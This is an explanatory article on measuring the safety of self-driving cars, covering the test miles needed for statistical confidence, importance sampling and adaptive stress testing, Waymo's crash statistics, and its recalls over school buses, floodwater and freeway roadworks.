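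Repeating the pedestrian cases 100 times also makes them look 100 times as likely. A network that estimates probabilities would then learn to predict a pedestrian behind about 1% of vans instead of 0.01%. Slowing down a little may still be sensible, but braking hard that often would annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind. Liu and Feng also warn of the opposite error, in which a policy underestimates a rare danger and may not react in time.

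A policy can learn the wrong behaviour from generated scenes that differ from real traffic. *World Engine*'s traffic model, for example, is less accurate for pedestrians and cyclists. A policy trained with too many implausibly aggressive drivers could learn to leave gaps so large that it blocks ordinary traffic.

The reward may not suit an emergency either. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may have to drive partly off the road to avoid a crash, and that the usual time-to-collision measure is hard to apply to something like a flock of birds. Like the PDM Score, *World Engine*'s reward drops to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. A policy trained with that reward therefore gets no reward for swerving onto the verge to avoid hitting a child, however many emergencies it practises.

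## How can safety be measured when serious crashes are so rare?

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that about 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2025. A test fleet can therefore drive for years without a death, whether or not its policy is safer than a human driver. Engineers can use statistics to calculate how many miles would be enough to tell the difference. Simulation can find failures much sooner, but its results depend on how closely it matches real traffic.

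### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below the human rate, the fleet has to drive so far that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

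n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The number of test miles required, n, rises as human drivers get safer. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2024, n is about 250 million miles. At the 2025 rate, it is 272 million. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives NHTSA's early estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which would raise n to 294 million.

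This is the shortest possible test, because it allows no deaths at all. At the 2025 rate, each death adds well over 100 million miles:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

A death counts no matter who caused it, because the human death rate also includes every death. Even a good car may well fail to cover 272 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of doing so.

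In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles, so the largest operators can now reach distances of this order.

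It takes far more driving to show a modest improvement. Write λ₀ for the human death rate and λ for the car's. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the car's rate is lower, a fleet needs approximately

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

miles. The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. For a car that is 20% safer than a human, Kalra and Paddock get about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the cars would be involved in about 99 deaths, compared with 124 at the human rate. For a car that is 5% safer, the answer is 215 billion miles.

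A regulator could set a weaker standard, such as the non-inferiority test that Kalra and Paddock mention. This test only has to show that the car is not worse than a human driver by more than a small margin. If the car is actually 20% safer and the margin is 20%, the same formula gives about 2.8 billion miles.

The human death rate is an estimate, but all of these figures treat it as exact. It also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. The rate depends on which vehicles it includes. For motorcycles it is about 23, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and make the test longer.

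### Counting lesser crashes

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure them sooner. Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks are 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with none during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
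| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list response to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) argues that crashes may be a better measure than deaths. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and self-driving cars will still have them. On his reading of RAND's graph, 100 cars each driving 10,000 miles could cover the necessary distance in a year.

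His argument works if a self-driving car's crashes are about as likely to kill as a human driver's. But a policy might avoid most low-speed collisions and still fail to detect some pedestrians, whom a seat belt doesn't protect. If it has half as many crashes as human drivers, but each is three times as likely to be fatal, it causes 50% more deaths.

Less serious crashes can show how often a car crashes and reveal a bad driving policy early, but they can't establish the car's death rate without separate evidence of how severe its crashes are. The human benchmark is also less reliable for minor crashes, because many drivers never report them. Kalra and Paddock estimate 382 crashes per 100 million miles when unreported crashes are included, twice the reported figure.

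### Evidence after retraining

A safety estimate based on miles driven assumes that the same system drove all of them. But companies keep retraining their networks, and a new checkpoint may behave differently in untested situations even if its loss has hardly changed.

Suppose an operator releases ten versions of its policy, and each drives 30 million miles without a death. The combined 300 million miles are enough to show that the average death rate across the ten versions is below the human one. But the latest version has driven only 30 million miles, which by the same formula rules out only rates above 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The operator can count the older miles towards the new version only to the extent that it has reason to think the change did no harm.

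Regression testing provides some of those grounds. Engineers store scenarios, such as past crashes, near misses and hazards they have designed, and run the old and the new checkpoint through all of them. These are made-up results for 10,000 scenarios:

| | New checkpoint passes | New checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old checkpoint passes** | 9,740 | 60 |
| **Old checkpoint fails** | 110 | 90 |

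The new checkpoint fails in 150 scenarios, down from 200 for the old one, but 60 of these are scenarios the old one handled. If those 60 involve children near schools, the engineers may well decide not to release the new checkpoint.

Even if the new checkpoint broke none of the 10,000 scenarios, it could have a new fault that the test missed. A fault that appears in 1 of 100,000 similar scenarios would have a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The stored scenarios also come from situations that people have already examined. If engineers add old failures to the training data, the network may pass those scenarios because it has memorized them, as planners seem to do with familiar streets.

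### Importance sampling

Engineers can save a great deal of simulation by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. After n simulated scenarios drawn from q, the estimated probability of a crash is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) × crash(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here crash(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The weight W reduces each crash's contribution by the same factor by which the altered traffic made its scenario more common. This method is called importance sampling, and its estimate is right on average as long as q includes every scenario in which the car could crash.

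Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 passes, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases. The crash probability is then 1 in 100,000 per pass. Estimating it to within 20% by Kalra and Paddock's method takes about 96 crashes, or 9.6 million passes in normal simulated traffic.

If the pedestrian instead steps out in half of the simulated passes, each of those passes gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 passes, the pedestrian steps out in about 1,000, and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001, which is correct and takes nearly 5,000 times fewer passes than simulating pedestrians at their real frequency.

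The same design can mislead if the engineers have overlooked another kind of crash. Suppose the car also scrapes the van once in a million passes, when no pedestrian is there. The scrape has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a test of 2,000 passes, so the test will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate about 9% too low. If the scrape does appear, it has a weight of about 2, and the estimate is roughly 90 times too high. These errors average out over many tests, but an engineer usually has the results of only one.

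*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, with one car braking behind another. The researchers calculated a set of safe starting conditions by assuming that the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then limited it to 3. Using plain simulation with 100 million samples, they estimated the probability of a collision at 0.845%. The estimates from importance sampling approached that value quickly, while those from the comparison method varied widely. Fatal crashes are much rarer than these collisions, so their probability is much harder to estimate.

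### Letting an optimizer look for failures

Choosing which events to make more common is hard when dozens of road users interact. Reinforcement learning can automate this choice. The optimizer adjusts a network that controls the traffic or other disturbances, and the network receives a higher reward when the car under test fails.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. In Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the search chooses a disturbance xₜ at every step, such as sensor noise or another vehicle's movement. With sₜ for the state of the simulation, it maximizes

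Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ)

among the sequences that end in failure. Adding up the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the best sequence is the likeliest one.

Likelihood matters because almost any car will crash if the simulated traffic is hostile enough. Suppose an oncoming car could swerve into the lane at the last moment, with a probability of 1 in a billion. Suppose also that the camera could miss a pedestrian in three frames in a row, with a probability of 1 in 100 for each frame, or 1 in a million altogether. The search should return the second failure because it is a thousand times more likely and engineers may be able to fix it.

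That million-to-one figure depends on the method's assumption that disturbances at different moments are independent. A camera that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. The real probability could then be closer to 1 in 100, and the search would have ranked the danger far too low.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on software that prevents aircraft from colliding. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. The paper found that deep reinforcement learning searched more efficiently than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of events, and discovered failures that were more likely to occur.

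The search used in adaptive stress testing can go wrong in much the same way as reward hacking. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to keep finding the same types. When the researchers added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. The method also doesn't give a crash rate, and finding no crashes doesn't prove that none are possible.

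Lee and colleagues' differential version can be used after retraining. It runs the old and new systems in parallel simulations and searches for the most likely sequence of events in which the new system fails and the old one doesn't. Unlike a library of stored scenarios, it can find a new weakness that nobody had thought to test. They used it to compare a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with its predecessor, so its value for retrained driving networks is plausible but not yet shown.

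### Training the other drivers

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) combines learned attacks with an unbiased estimate of the crash rate. Most vehicles in the simulation drive normally, but occasionally one makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Importance weights correct the estimate for how often these manoeuvres happen.

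Feng and colleagues published a later method, dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature* in 2023. It trains the background vehicles only on moments that could lead to a crash. Liu and Feng recommend training the car itself the same way.

Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that testing against simulated bad drivers can reduce the miles needed by 99.99%, or a factor of 10,000. Its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. Both figures come from the team's own university. The researchers ran a real car on two closed tracks, one urban and one highway, with virtual traffic around it. The method therefore reduces the miles needed to test a car against that traffic, but not the amount of real driving data needed to make the traffic realistic.

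A group that includes Liu and Feng has since built this approach into a proposed test for independent assessors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how the simulation chooses an attacker at each moment:

1. For every nearby vehicle and every manoeuvre it could make, multiply the probability that a human driver would do it by the probability that it would cause a crash. A model of human driving stands in for the car under test.
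2. Add up the results for each vehicle, and pick the one with the highest total.
3. Make that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, and leave the others to drive normally.
4. Multiply the weight of the whole drive by P/q for the chosen manoeuvre.

Suppose a driver cuts in sharply at one in 1,000 opportunities, with a 50% chance of causing a crash, and brakes gently at one in 10, with a 0.01% chance of causing one. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0005 for the cut-in and 0.00001 for the braking, so the simulation concentrates on the cut-in. If the altered traffic makes the cut-in happen at half of the opportunities, its weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

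Step 1 can miss dangers unique to the self-driving car. If the car stops for no reason where a human would keep going, the human model won't rate the vehicle behind as a threat.

### One crash every 332 miles

In the second part of the study, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They began with 14 basic skills, each in many variations that they sorted by how hard the car would have to brake. They ran every variation three times, and a single collision meant that the car failed the skill. Autoware passed six. These are some of the results:

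| Situation | Variations | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Oncoming vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Unprotected left turn by the car | 91 | 3% |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |

The method also calculates a confidence level for each skill that the car passes. It assumes that a car that handles one variation will very probably handle similar ones. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed variation to zero. Without that assumption, if the 36 cut-ins were a random sample, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 8% of cut-ins.

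In the next stage, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site while the background traffic made adversarial maneuvers against it. In one small roundabout, it sometimes planned a new path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a set of fixed variations could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

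The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate used for human drivers, one crash every 333,000 miles. The estimate demonstrates the procedure, but a car this unsafe hardly needs importance sampling. In ordinary simulated traffic, it would crash 96 times in about 32,000 miles, enough to measure its rate to within 20%. The same precision would take 32 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver, so the method needs to be shown to work on cars that safe.

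Liu and colleagues also ran a Tesla with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on the real test track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases. They present this as a check that the procedure works with a real vehicle, not a full assessment. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, a car that fails in a quarter of such cases would have a 6% chance of passing all ten.

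### When the simulation is wrong

More simulation reduces the random error in an estimate, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the simulation itself. In the parked-van example, suppose pedestrians step out five times as often as the simulation assumes. Suppose also that the simulation gives the car every pedestrian's exact position, while the real cameras miss 5% of pedestrians and the car always hits the ones they miss. The chance of hitting a pedestrian who steps out is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% instead of 10%. With both errors, the real crash rate is more than seven times the estimate.

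The Autoware result has both kinds of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the planner exact information about the objects around the car, both in simulation and in the matching track test. The estimate of one crash every 332 miles therefore excludes crashes caused by failing to detect an object. Liu and colleagues name the realism of the sensor data and of human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

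The researchers checked their simulated human drivers against real ones. Without a self-driving car in the traffic, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The mix of crash types also closely matched records from Ann Arbor.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they had adjusted the simulation to produce it. Simulated drivers crash because they sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. For each type of human error i, Liu and colleagues multiplied its probability by a factor Iᵢ between 0.5 and 2, chosen to minimize

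Σₖ |Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ − Rₖ|

where Rₖ is the real frequency of crash type k, and Aₖᵢ is how much error i contributes to it in the simulation. They then ran the simulation again and repeated the adjustment until the results settled. A close match shows that the fitting worked. It doesn't show that the simulation would predict crashes in another city, or how people would behave around a car that drives unlike a human. For ordinary traffic measures, such as speeds and waiting times at lights, they had no real data from the site to compare.

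On the track, the real Autoware car collided with virtual vehicles in several ways, and Liu and colleagues describe these crashes as consistent with the simulation. They give no crash rate for these laps. The same simulated drivers controlled the traffic in both settings, so the comparison tests the car's physical response more than the realism of the traffic.

Other researchers are trying to rely less on assumed frequencies. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes biases in how existing simulations of dangerous driving represent behaviour, movement and the frequency of events. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. But crash records alone can't show how often similar situations end safely, which is also needed to calculate a crash rate.

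*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, regardless of how often each scenario occurs. The paper argues that, for comparing highly automated cars, this gives approximately the same result as crash probabilities. That can't be true of every pair of cars, because a car that fails in 1% of the space, all of it ordinary merging, will crash more often than one that fails in 2%, all of it bizarre events.

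A stronger check on a simulator would be to fit it to crashes in one city and test whether it predicts crashes in another. An operator could also use the simulator to predict more frequent events, such as hard braking, and compare the predictions with data from its cars on the road. If the simulator predicts that the cars will brake hard 50 times per 1,000 miles and they do so 80 times, there is little reason to trust the simulator's crash estimates. A correct prediction would be encouraging, but the simulator could still be wrong about fatal crashes, which are much rarer.

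## What does the road record show?

Waymo's cars have driven far enough without a human at the wheel for a direct comparison with human drivers on injuries, though not yet on deaths. They do much better than people on average, but they have made the same dangerous mistake around school buses many times, including after the company installed a fix.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its own comparison. The latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

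| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals as bars on charts, but its crash counts are enough to estimate them. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, and the interval runs from 79% to 85%.

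Waymo recorded only 3 serious crashes, so two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. It counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to publish a separate death rate, which fits the earlier calculation of how many miles such a comparison needs.

The advantage also varies by type of crash. These are the main types that injured someone:

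| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes are rear-end collisions. In some, another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car, but Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the totals can't show how often the Waymo car had braked without a good reason.

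### Where the human benchmark comes from

Waymo reports injury rates 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The rates for Waymo's cars are similar in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 respectively.

Waymo calculates the benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes. It can't adjust for time of day, since the mileage figures are annual averages.

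The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but there are two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a robotaxi fleet's, because the fleet records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. In 2022, Americans had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

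Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to include those that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment explains only a small part of the reduction.

According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics argue that comparing Waymo's new, sensor-equipped cars with average human-driven cars, including old ones and those with distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

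Insurance data partly address the objection about old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. These figures suggest that people in recent models have about 20% fewer injury claims than the average driver, which is far too little to account for Waymo's lead. The study doesn't isolate the effect of emergency braking, though, and it was still under peer review when Waymo cited it.

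Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards showing totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Driving more miles wouldn't resolve this criticism, because a car can block a street or break a traffic law without causing a crash.

### An independent count

The main independent check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The researchers took the reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents where the automation was off or no real crash occurred. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept 22% of them.

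Waymo cars without a driver had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had over the same distance in the same cities. If the human rate is exact, the interval for that reduction is about 59% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than the human one, but the sample was small.

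The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. Unreported crashes, however, make human drivers look safer in police data. The analysis is independent, but the crash reports and mileage it uses both come from Waymo.

### Why Tesla's count can't be compared

Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its robotaxis by February 2026. Infobae reports 797 crashes for Waymo in six months. These numbers don't show which company's cars are safer, because the fleets differ in size and NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Tesla's rate would be 14 crashes per million miles if its robotaxis had driven 1 million miles, but 2.8 if they had driven 5 million.

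IIHS says that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. Mileage alone would not show how safe the software is, because companies don't have to report whether a human was supervising during those miles, and a supervisor can prevent crashes that the software would have caused. Crashes may also differ in severity. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, puts the share of its crashes that involved any injury at about 10.7% between June 2025 and May 2026.

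### The school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Under Texas law, drivers must stop and wait until the signals are off. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports about a Waymo car in Georgia. By 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka had asked Waymo about 19 violations in Austin in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). She also asked whether Waymo would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the city's school district had requested.

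Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the problem before a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car forward to clear the way.

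Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then passed the stop arm. Its engineers identified the fault in October. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

This explanation may not cover every violation. Austin alone had 19 incidents, while Waymo linked 12 citations across all cities to the fault, though not every violation leads to a citation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

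Violations continued after the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because installation took 12 days. This delay can't explain the incidents in January 2026, because every car had had the fix for two months by then. By late that month, Austin's total had reached 23.

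The best-documented of these later cases is in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

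This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall, because the car stopped and then moved on after a person gave it the wrong answer. But the software needed human help with a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, and it then acted on an answer that conflicted with its camera images. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

NHTSA reportedly opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to check whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post quoting the filing, says the total number is hidden.

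The fix could have lowered the violation rate even though most of the violations came after it, because the period after it was much longer. In a made-up example, the cars commit 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the next 27 school weeks. The weekly rate halves, from 2.2 to 1.1, yet 60% of the violations come after the fix. A proper comparison would divide the violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars met. Waymo has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, but the recall report gives no violation rate for either the cars or human drivers.

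Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and some violations, such as the first known case on 22 September, don't lead to a citation.

The fix didn't end the violations, though it may have corrected the specific fault that Waymo described. According to the record, that fault came from an interaction between predicting other road users and giving way to priority vehicles. The record doesn't show whether a neural network, a hand-written rule or both produced the behaviour, and the cause field on the recall form is blank. It also shows an operational failure on 12 January, when the remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

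### Floodwater and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles.

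The car had detected the danger from the water but continued, and the record doesn't show why. Waymo immediately changed its maps and restricted driving when and where faster roads might flood. These changes kept cars away from the hazard, but they don't show that bad maps caused the incident. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) described the final remedy as still under development.

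A recall of 3,871 vehicles over freeway roadworks followed in the summer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six occasions in April when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

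Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, and the report doesn't specify which applied to which car. Neither explanation shows whether training caused the errors. The remedy changed the software and operations, including the handling of planned construction zones and the help available from remote assistants.

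### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, as children were arriving. She ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and sustained minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Blad that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

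If the model is right, the difference matters a great deal, because impact energy grows with the square of speed. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. But the comparison takes the situation as given, including the car's speed when the child appeared. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing double-parked cars and children outside a school.

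By a rough calculation, a car going only slightly slower might have stopped just before reaching the child. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. Going from 17 to 6 mph lowers it by 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would stop a car that started at √253, or about 16 mph. At that speed, though, the car and the child would also have been in slightly different positions.

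NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into this earlier stage. The investigation will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time of day, the nearby school and the children around it, how the system is meant to behave in school zones, and whether it keeps to speed limits there.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarizes the NTSB's preliminary findings, in which a girl got out of a car queuing at a junction and crossed in front of it before a Waymo hit her. The findings don't identify a cause, such as a learned policy, a speed rule or a map. The police or an investigator could still find that the software responded as well as could reasonably be expected.

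### The power cut in San Francisco

A power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm. With so many lights out, the requests piled up and some cars waited too long for an answer.

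By Waymo's account, the failure was at least partly operational, because a procedure that worked for one dark traffic light couldn't handle hundreds. But the software decides whether to ask for help, and Waymo's explanation doesn't establish whether training or a written rule governs that decision. Crash statistics usually don't capture a stationary car that blocks a junction.

### A good average with a repeated failure

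An injury rate is an average over miles, just as a training loss is an average over examples, so both can hide rare situations. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a robotaxi meets one stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, illegally passes 1 in 100 of them, and injures someone in 1 of every 1,000 illegal passes. These violations would add 0.001 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.671.

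Even if the car passed every stopped school bus it met, the rate would rise only to 0.77, still 80% below the human benchmark, though parents would not accept such a car near a school. Most violations don't injure anyone, so the only way to find a failure like this early is to count the violations.

Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets, so the cars that drove into freeway construction zones couldn't have affected the comparison, even if they had crashed.

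Cars running the same software can all fail in the same way, unlike human drivers, who make mistakes for many different reasons. Seven cars entered closed freeway lanes on the same day, 18 May. The August software release brought the school-bus fault to thousands of cars within weeks, and the fix reached all of them in 12 days.

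## What must a developer show before release?

No single test can show that a new checkpoint is safe enough for the road, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes Waymo's safety case as a formal explanation of how the company decides that its cars can drive on public roads without a human driver.

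### A safety case for school buses

"The car is safe around school buses" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, within its service area, the car stops for a school bus with flashing red lights and waits until the signals are off, in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters. (The figure is made up.) The argument divides this claim into parts that engineers can check separately:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
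|---|---|---|
| The car detects the bus and its signals | Detection results for every type of bus in the area, including at night and in rain | Low sun hides the red lights from the camera |
| The policy stops and waits | Closed-loop tests in simulation and on a track, with long waits | The car follows other drivers who illegally pass the bus |
| Nothing else moves the car too early | Tests of the whole system, including remote assistance | A remote assistant wrongly reports that the signals are off |
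| The evidence applies to this release | Test records for this checkpoint, or reasons why older results still count | A change to the prediction software alters how the car treats buses |

In safety engineering, a defeater is a fact that undermines a claim. Waymo's school-bus violations involved at least two defeaters from the table: the software change and the remote assistant's wrong answer.

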